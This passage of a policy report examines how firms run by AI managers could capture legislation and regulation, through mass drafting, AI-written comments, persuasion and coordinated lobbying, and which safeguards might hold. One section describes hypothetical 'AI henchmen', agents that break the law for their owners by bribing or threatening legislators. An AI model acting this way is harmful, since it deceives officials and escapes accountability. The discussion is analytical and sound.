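In practice, staff with too much to read would probably favour people they trust. A lobbyist who could guarantee that staff would consider a proposal would raise the proposal's value from $500 to $5,000. The same guarantee would have been worth nothing when only 100 proposals arrived. Cheap drafting could therefore make personal connections more valuable.

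Firms could partly avoid this limit by lobbying more legislatures, since each has its own staff. Schneier and Sanders expected AI to make it easier to lobby many state and local bodies at once. They added that winning a seat in those bodies costs tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions, so a single donor can have a lot of influence. Small edits to a bill already likely to pass also need less attention. The casinos and hotels that wanted 54 extra words in 2015 needed help from one powerful senator, and most other members probably never read the words.

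### Comments that agencies have to answer

AI could strengthen information capture more than lobbying in legislatures, because an agency that ignores a significant comment on a proposed rule may lose in court, while a legislator is free to ignore a letter. For example, a manufacturer now needs engineers and lawyers to write 3,000 pages of comments about battery fires. An AI system could write them in an afternoon and add a detailed objection to every clause of the rule.

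This might not work. In a study of federal rules, Love found that agencies usually left the binding text unchanged even when they cited a comment. Officials and consumer groups can also use AI to read what firms submit. The consumer group whose only engineer would have needed 75 working days to check the manufacturer's filing could use AI to quickly find the few dozen pages that mattered. But if those pages contained misleading test results, somebody might have to repeat the tests in a laboratory.

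### Could AI managers lobby together?

AI managers could greatly reduce the organising costs that, in Olson's account, often keep large groups from acting together. A thousand firms now need a trade association, staff and many meetings to agree on a position, but their AI managers could compare positions and settle on a text in minutes. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, although they can't agree on prices.

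Firms run by copies of one model might ask for similar rules without any agreement between them. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six families of language models debated constitutional rules, with a single family playing every participant in each session. The families agreed on a basic set of provisions, but beyond that each had its own consistent legal orientation. That consistency might not carry over to business, because no profits depended on these debates. Two battery makers with different factories would still want different rules, even if the same model ran both.

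It's less clear that using the same model would stop firms from leaving the cost to others. In an industry of five equal firms, a firm that spends a dollar to win the industry $3 gets back only 60 cents. But if all five managers are copies of the same model in the same position, each might expect the others to do whatever it does. If all five spend a dollar, the industry gains $15 and each firm gets $3. A manager that treats the other firms' choices as fixed would keep its dollar, and an owner who cares only about his own firm might instruct it to reason that way.

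Some evidence suggests that AI agents can cooperate. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language models that proposed and voted on laws in a game showed trust, reciprocity and changing alliances. But people do the same in games, and large groups of people still struggle to organise.

A more dependable method would be a conditional promise, in which each AI manager commits money but pays only if enough other firms join. Consumers could do this too. If ten million people each let an AI assistant spend twenty cents on a campaign once enough others had agreed, they would raise $2 million. Consumers might gain more from this than an industry of five firms, which can already organise fairly easily. But consumers would first have to trust the software with their money and bother to turn it on.

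### How persuasive is AI?

AI can already persuade people better than skilled humans, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI shifted their views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the questions and spent about eight hours preparing. The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus they could donate to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

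AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. This resembles information capture on a small scale.

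Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Covert persuasion has been much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against some participants' view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A company that wants to change voters' minds would therefore have to get them to sit through an argument, which most people have little reason to do.

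Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold drop in the drafting example.

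Newer models are probably more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that seven models, as a group, outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But a better model doesn't make strangers more willing to talk. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that American campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterms. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, written that November, Tadepalli (2026) saw no evidence that AI persuasion was working outside studies.

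None of these experiments tested legislators, who hear arguments as part of their job and usually know what a lobbyist wants, which may protect them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 policy issues on which AI had previously been persuasive. It estimated that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect on all 60, while a simpler label made little difference. An AI-run firm might do better by persuading voters to write to their representatives, because voters may not know who is behind the message.

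Hackenburg and colleagues think the same technology might help charities compete with richer rivals. They also point out that a model's supplier can decide which positions it will argue for. If thousands of firms lobbied with one company's model, that company could have more influence over policy than any one of those firms.

Some of today's AI companies, though run by people, may already be using AI in this way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that tried to discredit its critics.

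### What still takes people

Every bill still needs a human sponsor. Schneier and Sanders thought that AI could find a profitable amendment and plan a campaign for it, but that human lobbyists would still have to supply the access and the money. Studies of congressional staff who became lobbyists support their view about access. An AI system could learn everything such a lobbyist knows about product safety, but it would lack the relationship the lobbyist built by working with a senator for ten years.

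An AI-run firm can still hire that lobbyist, and it can fund political campaigns within the same legal limits as any other company. Connections can be bought, and they are not especially expensive. But the firm can't copy a lobbyist as it can copy a draft. Only a few people have worked closely with a given committee chair. If a thousand more firms wanted to hire them, their fees would rise, and much of the benefit would go to the lobbyists.

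An AI-run firm would find it harder to influence officials with the prospect of a job, because it might have few jobs to offer. An official might also doubt that the firm would keep an unspoken promise of a job if its owner could replace the AI manager next month. The firm could still arrange for a lobbying company to hire the official.

A firm with few workers would also lose the influence that comes from employing voters. If the battery factory with 2,000 workers needed only 100, the local legislator could worry much less about its closing, and the company would have fewer employees to recruit for its political campaigns. A company that hands its management to AI will probably automate other work too, though it could still employ thousands of people to drive vans or pack boxes.

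Taxes might make up for some of the lost influence. Delaware depends heavily on company taxes and fees, so its officials have a strong reason to keep registered companies happy, even those with few employees in the state.

### Would governments need their citizens less?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole countries. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes and to staff public offices, the police and the army. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its government might similarly come to depend on the companies that owned or used the AI. Those companies could spend their wealth on changing policy, and the new policies could make them richer.

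This would matter far more than a favourable clause in a battery law, but the evidence for it is weaker. Citizens would still have votes even if they paid little tax. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil. AI-run firms would have to become a large part of the economy before any government depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen without anyone planning it, so some of it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent.

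### Employees who refuse or leak

People inside a company can refuse an order or tell a reporter about it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that AI agents might do neither. They call agents "AI henchmen" if they will break the law whenever it serves the person they work for. Such an agent might be willing to bribe or threaten legislators. It would be less likely than a human accomplice to testify in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with government, where officials who might refuse to cooperate make it harder for a leader to seize power.

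For lobbying, losing employees who might leak documents could matter more than losing employees who might refuse to take part. Much of the best evidence about how companies influence law comes from private documents, such as the emails about Citigroup's draft, Amazon's notes on its own lobbying and Intuit's plans to keep the IRS out of tax software. An AI-run firm would have fewer people who could pass such documents to a reporter. It might keep more detailed records than a human-run company, but outsiders would need a way to see them.

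Refusal is a weaker safeguard against capture because most capture is legal. Lobbyists may sometimes decline lawful work on principle, but the cases of industry drafting show little sign of it. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories. The models could substantially increase people's belief in the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders.

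An AI manager that refused to lie or break the law wouldn't pay a bribe or invent test results. It could still ask a legislator to give firms ninety days to report a fire, since that request is legal and can be made without lying. A firm run by such an AI might commit fewer crimes than a human-run one but capture just as much legislation.

### Could the weaker side gain more?

Cheap expertise should be most useful to people who have little expertise now. Large companies can already afford good lawyers, but many consumer groups can't. Nay suggested in 2023 that AI could make lobbying relatively more affordable for nonprofits and ordinary citizens, although he thought campaign donations arguably had more influence than anything a language model could write.

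A company might have $5 million to spend on lobbying while a consumer group has $100,000. If fighting over one clause costs $50,000, the company can fight over 100 clauses and the group over two. If the cost falls to $500, the company can fight over 10,000 and the group over 200. The company still has fifty times as much capacity, but if only 150 clauses a year seriously affect consumers, the group can now contest all of them.

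That advantage would disappear if the company used its extra capacity to propose thousands of new clauses that the group had to check. The outcome would then depend largely on whether finding a harmful clause takes less work than writing one. An AI system might easily catch an edit that a human reader would miss. But the text of the battery bill doesn't show that the manufacturer can sell off a defective batch in sixty days, and without that fact the ninety-day deadline looks harmless.

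Part-time legislatures may have the most to gain. An AI system can now give a legislator with hardly any staff much of the free help that made ALEC useful, without the legislator having to adopt a business group's aims. The sponsor of Virginia's privacy law, who had only Amazon's draft, could today get several alternatives within an hour. Before signing on to the asbestos bill, the Pennsylvania legislator Thomas Murt could have learned what it did from an AI summary.

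Researchers have begun to test AI as an adviser to legislators. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gave six models real proposals from the Romanian Senate and compared their answers with the official memoranda explaining each proposal. This measures how well a model reproduces the stated reasons for a law, but not whether it would notice a favour that the memorandum left out, which is what a legislator would most need to know.

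Legislators who relied on AI advice would also depend on the companies that supply it, and those companies lobby on AI law. Better advice would not change what legislators want, either. Many of those who introduced ALEC's bills agreed with them, and House Republicans had wanted to weaken the swaps rule before Citigroup helped with the text. AI could help legislators catch clauses they would reject if they understood them, but it would do much less about clauses they already support.

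## Which safeguards have worked against human capture?

Governments have tried many ways to limit industry's influence over law, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few. Even good studies usually measure something easier to count than capture, such as how many former legislators register as lobbyists. The strongest result comes from small public offices that oppose electricity companies' requests to raise prices.

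### Giving legislators their own experts

A legislature with its own researchers has less need for a lobbyist's free work, and the state legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most text. The evidence for Congress is thinner. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that after the House barred groups of members from using official resources for shared staff, the members who had led those groups became less effective lawmakers by several measures. This suggests that staff help members legislate, but it is not evidence that industry took over the staff's work.

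Nonpartisan drafting offices solve the narrower problem of poorly drafted bills. If a manufacturer proposed a ninety-day deadline for reporting battery fires, the office's lawyers would make sure the deadline was clear and fitted existing law, but it isn't their job to ask why the manufacturer wanted ninety days.

Congress once had its own agency for studying the likely effects of new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Representative Chuck Mosher said at the time that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned", although he was comparing Congress with federal agencies, not with industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the office produced about 750 assessments and other papers. Critics thought it worked slowly, was sometimes biased and duplicated the work of other bodies. The complaint about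 speed was serious, because members had little use for a report that arrived after they had voted.

By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress stopped its funding that year as part of a pledge to cut legislative staff, and the office closed on September 29, according to its farewell publication, *The OTA Legacy*. Nobody seems to have measured whether industry gained influence as a result.

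Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. According to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, 34 representatives asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026.

The main replacement is a science and technology team that Congress's audit agency, GAO, created in 2019 with 49 analysts and plans for 140. GAO's budget is also a political target. In May 2026 a House committee voted to cut it by $200 million (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). In November, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) described a bill that would instead raise the budget by nearly 6 percent.

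The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the team into law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year, about a third of the old office's final budget in 2019 dollars. The bill still needed sponsors in July. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would add a separate science adviser for Congress.

House members might also spend a bigger office budget on something other than experts. *Partisan Competition and Legislative Capacity* found that their investment in legislative work fell between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. And once Congress has trained experts, lobbying firms can hire them away.

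### Showing who lobbied and what they wrote

Disclosure works only if somebody reads what lobbyists disclose and can act on it in time. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and report their clients, income and the general subjects they worked on. Lobbyists don't have to name the legislators they met or file the draft bill text they gave them.

The law also leaves out a lot of lobbying work. A person usually counts as a lobbyist for a client only if she contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying. A former senator who works forty hours a week for a battery company could spend seven of them lobbying without registering. Public testimony and written comments on proposed rules don't count as lobbying contacts, although anyone can usually read them.

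The European Union encourages lobbyists to register by restricting their access to officials. Its Transparency Register is not compulsory for everyone, but European commissioners and their senior officials are supposed to meet only lobbyists who have joined it, and they publish records of their meetings. A company can still approach the national governments that vote on EU laws, where the register has much less force.

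Neither system would have shown that Citigroup wrote most of the swaps bill. A legislative footprint, which lists who supplied text for each bill, might have. The European Parliament adopted a partial version in 2023. The member in charge of a report has to attach a list of the people and organisations that provided input, but the member alone is responsible for its accuracy, and the list doesn't show which clauses they influenced. A stronger version would publish each submission beside the passage it changed. Lobbyists could still avoid disclosure by making suggestions over the phone or giving text to a friendly member who passes it on as her own.

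Exposure has changed the result in individual cases. Representative Kildee switched his vote after learning about Citigroup's role, and after ProPublica's reporting, Congress dropped the clause that would have made Free File permanent. But in both cases the information came from reporters, not from a register. Dorrell (2021), in *Lobbying Regulations and Unintended Consequences of Interest Group Influence*, points to some evidence that state lobbying rules may even increase interest groups' influence. This may be because paperwork discourages small groups more than large ones.

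### Making officials wait before they lobby

Waiting periods are meant to keep former officials from lobbying until the connections they made in office have weakened. Forty states had such laws by December 2025. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared states that adopted them with states that adopted them later or never did. Without a law, 6.1 percent of legislators registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office. The laws cut that share by 3.9 percentage points, or 64 percent.

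This is strong evidence that the laws change careers. It may overstate how much they change influence, because a former legislator who advises a lobbying firm without registering would count as a success.

The laws also discouraged some people from running for office. The average number of new candidates per race fell by 0.14 from 0.92 before a law, and the share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31 percent. Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay out. Fisman and colleagues explain that people with strong ideological motives will run anyway, while others give more weight to what they can earn later.

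Federal officials can avoid their waiting period by keeping their salaries below the threshold at which it applies ($172,400 in 2021 for most agencies). *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that staff at 33 agencies clustered just below the threshold, giving up an average of $6,400 to stay there. Wirsching found the same pattern among congressional staff after a 2007 ethics law, particularly among those whose connections were most valuable to lobbying firms.

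The rule did seem to affect decisions at the Securities and Exchange Commission. After the commission lost its exemption in 2013, its lawyers above the salary threshold took more enforcement action. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of other policies. Extending the wait to two years would reduce leniency toward industry by only 0.5 percent. Doubling the chance of catching lenient regulators would halve leniency, but it would also reduce the supply of people willing to work for the government by 4.1 percent. These are simulations, but they suggest that supervising officials while they are in office matters more than a longer wait afterwards.

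The effects on policy are weaker. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examined electricity prices from 1960 to 1996. Prices for industrial customers grew more slowly for about three years after a state adopted a waiting period, then returned to their earlier trend. Households and small businesses saw no benefit. Large industrial customers are well organised, so weakening the utilities' influence may have increased theirs.

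Municipal bonds provide a more encouraging case. Fisman and colleagues describe research by Brancaccio and Kang (2025), who found that restrictions on officials involved in issuing bonds led to simpler bonds. This is consistent with less influence for the banks that sell them. But Brancaccio and Kang caution that simpler bonds aren't necessarily better for the government, because complicated ones can give it more flexibility in repaying its debts.

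These safeguards depend on enforcement. The first Trump administration banned its appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, but Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door* found little evidence that the administration was enforcing the ban.

### Paying someone to argue for consumers

An electric utility that wants to raise its prices usually has to ask a state commission, which holds a hearing called a rate review. The commission decides which costs customers should cover and what return shareholders may earn on their investment. If shareholders have invested $1 billion, a return of 11 percent gives them $110 million a year. Reducing the return to 10.55 percent saves customers $4.5 million a year.

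No single household would hire an expert to argue over half a percentage point. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up public consumer advocates to do so on customers' behalf. Some states fund them through a charge on utility bills, as NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022) explains. The charge addresses Olson's problem of organising large groups, because no customer can leave the cost to others.

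A consumer advocate can read a utility's filings, call witnesses and appeal to the courts. In 2006 the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11 percent return. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents Illinois consumers, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, slightly less than the 10.19 percent its staff had recommended.

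Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower than those in states without one, all else equal. That reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent. A typical advocate's office cost only $1 million to $2 million a year.

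The study compares each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states can't explain the result. But sixteen states had created their advocates before 1980, so this comparison depends on the other seventeen. Many of those created theirs in the early 1980s, and allowed returns fell nationwide after the mid-1980s as interest rates dropped. Fremeth and colleagues account for interest rates, but a similar trend could still explain part of the result.

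A lower return is also not always better for the public, since investors may put less money into the power grid. Other customers pay for some of what households save. RMI, an energy research group, cites an estimate that advocates saved residential customers $42 a year by influencing how commissions divided costs among types of customer, so businesses presumably paid more.

*Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that politics predicted the creation of consumer advocates better than rising fuel costs did. Legislators who feared losing power seem to have created them to look after their supporters once they were out of office. That doesn't make the advocates less useful, but safeguards also favour particular groups.

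Utilities can avoid advocates by avoiding rate reviews. In states with an advocate, a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in a given year. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities control their costs more carefully when they expect a challenge. That would be good for customers, but a utility whose costs were falling could also avoid a review to keep its old, higher prices. Decisions have also moved outside rate reviews, and Katz and Schneider (2023) report that advocates with limited staff now have to follow working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well.

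### A full seat for public interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, would go further than paying for an advocate at hearings. They start from a dilemma about inspectors. An inspector who visits the same battery factory for ten years can build trust with its managers, which lets them fix problems without going to court, but the managers can also learn that she will overlook things. Rotating inspectors makes both corruption and useful cooperation harder.

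*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes keeping the long relationship between agency and company but adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would have all the information the agency has, a place in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute. An inspector couldn't protect the company by overlooking a fire hazard, because the group could take the company to court itself.

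The company might then try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the seat, and rival candidates to compete to represent each group, so that anyone who gets too friendly with the company risks losing the position. They would accept a self-interested group. A trade union could do the job for workplace safety, and an association of car rental firms might be a good guardian of car quality.

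They intended this for applying existing rules and thought that writing new ones would need wider participation. They also called their case "purely theoretical". A critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence. Competition for the seat would help only if several capable groups wanted it, and on an obscure subject there may be none.

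Several American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters directly, and technology companies have worked hard to keep a similar right out of state privacy laws. Their opposition suggests that they expect such a right to harm their interests, but it doesn't show that the public would benefit.

### Procedures that both sides can use

In a text published by the Tobin Project, Carpenter and Moss count court review, public comment and White House cost-benefit review among the existing US defences against capture, but industry uses all three as well. Agencies' duty to answer comments helped consumer advocates, because a utility commission that ignored their evidence could lose in court, but it also benefits a manufacturer that files 3,000 pages of comments.

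Other procedures have obvious gaps:

- Balanced committees. Federal law has required since 1972 that advisory committees be fairly balanced in their points of view. It leaves agencies a lot of freedom to decide what balance means, and it doesn't cover an official who simply phones one company at a time.
- Records of private contacts. The EPA's files let researchers discover how far industry dominated the early contacts on air pollution rules. Publishing such records during the process would let opponents respond, but an official can leave a conversation out.
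- Single-subject rules. Most state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, while Congress has no such limit and could attach the swaps change to a spending bill. Courts often interpret "subject" generously. Nebraska has the rule, and its legislature still put chatbot provisions into a bill on farm data.
- Expiry dates. A clause that expires forces its supporters to win again, perhaps in front of a more alert legislature. But renewal bills are hard to stop and attract other favours. The 54 words for casinos and hotels became law in a bill to extend expiring tax breaks.

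After the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give weight to the agency's view and must respect a statute that leaves a choice to the agency. Courts also still defer to agencies on most questions of fact and policy.

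The end of *Chevron* deference could make capturing an agency less valuable. The Supreme Court deferred to Citibank's regulator on late fees under *Chevron*. Today the judges would have to reach their own conclusion, so a friendly regulator would be less help. But a company that dislikes a strict rule now also has a better chance of defeating it in court, and companies can afford more lawsuits than consumer groups can.

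The decision probably also makes the wording of statutes matter more. Suppose Congress requires battery makers to report fires "promptly, as the agency shall define". The agency could still set the deadline at ten days. If a lobbyist got that last phrase deleted, a judge might decide that ninety days was prompt enough.

A company can also use procedure simply to cause delay, for example by filing repeated lawsuits and requests for reconsideration or by stalling a standards committee. Wei and colleagues suggest remedies for most kinds of industry influence on AI policy but say only that this one needs more research.

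### How strong is the evidence?

The table runs from the best-supported safeguard to the least.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer advocates | Lower allowed profits for utilities | Proof that the public gained overall, or that it works in other industries |
| Waiting periods | Far fewer ex-legislators registering to lobby; stricter enforcement at one agency | Lasting effects on laws or prices |
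| Legislative staff and experts | Better-resourced states copy less | A test of what happens to industry influence when a legislature hires more people |
| Duty to answer comments, with court review | Outsiders sometimes get rules changed | Whether outsiders gain more from it than industry does |
| Disclosure | A few cases in which exposure changed votes or text | A convincing evaluation of any lobbying register |

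There seems to be no good evaluation of whether balanced committees, contact records, single-subject rules, expiry dates, legislative footprints or Ayres and Braithwaite's full proposal reduces capture.

Ranking these safeguards by likely effect instead of strength of evidence could produce a quite different order. Waiting periods have better evidence than legislative staff partly because states adopted them in different years, which made before-and-after comparisons easy. Staff budgets tend to change gradually and for many reasons at once, so even a large benefit from increasing them would be hard to detect.

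## Would those safeguards hold against AI-run firms?

Many safeguards against capture depend on facts about people that may not be true of software. Agencies can meet their duty to answer comments only while comments take skilled labour to write. Comments show officials what the public thinks only if officials know who is writing. Penalties work if somebody fears them. Lobbying registers mostly record influence that takes a person's paid time or a noticeable amount of money. An AI-run firm could get around all of these safeguards, as firms run by people have already done with some of them.

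### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster speeds. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

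| Who was responsible | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing companies working for Broadband for America, an industry group | more than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | more than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The marketing companies attracted people with prizes such as gift cards, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). They also copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed to take part. One company used personal details stolen in a data breach. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

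Internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. That suggests the industry thought he already wanted it, so the comments may not have changed the result. There were also more fake comments against repeal than fake comments for it. But the fakes made the comments unreliable as a guide to public opinion, because officials could not easily identify the four million or so that may have been real.

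Three of the marketing companies agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million in penalties, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more and their principals later agreed to pay about $615,000. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. Three of the marketing companies had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced another million fake comments and over 3.5 million fake signatures, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

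An AI-run firm could use the same defence more easily. If its AI manager paid a marketing company for 10,000 letters without checking where the names came from, the owner could truthfully say that he knew nothing. Legislators could close this gap by treating information held by a company's AI system as known to the company, much as Delaware's draft law presumes that an AI agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions.

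### Did AI write the fake comments of 2025 and 2026?

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

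The case became the standard American example of AI-written comments. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes all 20,000 comments as AI-generated. But Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. A Sierra Club adviser doubts the denial, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

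Some of the emails were suspicious. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing his own agency's rule. Staff contacted 172 of the people whose names appeared on the emails, and only five replied. Two had sent theirs, and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are enough to show a problem, but too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. The emails may not have decided the vote, since a federal prosecutor had also threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

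Similar complaints have come from other places. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the San Francisco Bay Area's regional air agency at least 85 letters in the names of local people. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

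News From The States reports that three New Mexico residents told canvassers they opposed or doubted a planned data centre called Project Jupiter. The canvassers asked for their email addresses, and the residents soon got messages thanking them for comments to the state. A state legislator found that somebody had used her official address. Oracle published a reply for the project, which acknowledged allegations about "a small number of submissions" and said that its website had also passed on hundreds of comments against the data centre. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general wrote in October 2026 that a "substantial share" of the comments raised concerns.

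Reporters have not established that AI wrote the letters in any of these American cases. Agencies accepted names without checking them, and a person with a mailing list can exploit that without AI. AI makes fake letters harder to spot because it can word each one differently, while older campaigns often sent thousands of copies of one text.

A British service called Objector uses AI to write objections to planning applications for real people. It looks for grounds to oppose an application, then writes letters and speeches, according to *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Checking names wouldn't reduce the number of these objections, because the people are real and may mean what they send.

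### Checking names and sorting arguments

The New Mexico Environment Department now sends an automatic email to anyone who includes an email address with a comment, and the recipient can confirm the comment or report it as false (*NMED bolsters public comment protections*, 2026). The email is cheap and would have alerted the three residents. It won't stop someone who invents a person and opens an email account in that name, which software can do thousands of times.

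Requiring people to confirm their comments would be stricter, but it could exclude many real people. If the Southern California agency had counted only confirmed comments, it would have kept two of the 172 it checked. An immediate email would probably get more replies than a query months later, though some people would still miss it.

Agencies could avoid much of the problem by ignoring how many comments they get. The law requires them to answer significant points, so if 20,000 letters make twelve such points, the agency has to answer only those twelve. The White House budget office has explored using AI to sort comments by topic, which would work even if no two letters shared a sentence.

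Sorting comments helps less against a company that raises 3,000 different technical objections. Agencies could limit the length of companies' comments, as appeals courts limit briefs. An AI-run firm could get around the limit by dividing its objections among a dozen subsidiaries, so the limit would have to apply to the whole corporate group. A small manufacturer with an unusually complicated problem might also run out of space.

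### What a lobbying register would miss

Disclosure already reveals little about who paid for a particular campaign. Lobbying records show that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but not what the money was for. Takemura dates the Bay Area emails to 2025, so this money may not have paid for them.

AI would create a larger gap. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act generally covers only paid people who spend enough of their time lobbying. Suppose a battery company's AI manager drafts an amendment, emails it to all 535 members of Congress and answers their aides' questions for a month, while the owner spends ten minutes reading a summary. On a plain reading of the Act, nobody has to register, because the software isn't a paid person and the owner spends too little time on it. If the company also hires a human lobbyist to arrange meetings, her report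 would include her fee but not the AI's emails.

A law could instead require any company to register once it has sent officials a certain number of proposed legal changes, and to file the text of each. Registration would no longer depend on how many hours the work took or who wrote the text. Small charities that use AI to suggest amendments would face more paperwork, although individuals writing for themselves could be exempt. Someone would also have to read the filings, but AI could search them for clauses that later appeared in a bill.

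### Safeguards that don't depend on who runs the firm

Limits on officials' later employment would still hold because they apply to the official. A former senator who can't lobby for two years is under the same ban whether a human or an AI manager hires her. AI does add one risk if the ban covers only contact with officials. She could tell the firm's AI which aides matter and what persuades them, and it could write to them itself, though it would lack her personal relationships with them.

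Consumer advocates should also remain useful, because they can use AI to read a company's filings and can seek facts that the filings leave out. In a hearing on the battery rule, an advocate with access to the company's records could find out how quickly it sells off defective batches. If an AI ran the company, the advocate would need the right to search its logs, because a human witness who only read monthly summaries could tell the hearing little.

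### Should the government use AI too?

Legislators and agencies can use AI to compare a draft with published model bills, although the ACLU and Brown study suggests that such searches miss a lot. They can also ask the AI who would benefit from each clause.

Some agencies want AI mainly to write rules faster, which wouldn't protect anyone from capture. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the US Department of Transportation's plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we don't even need a very good rule."

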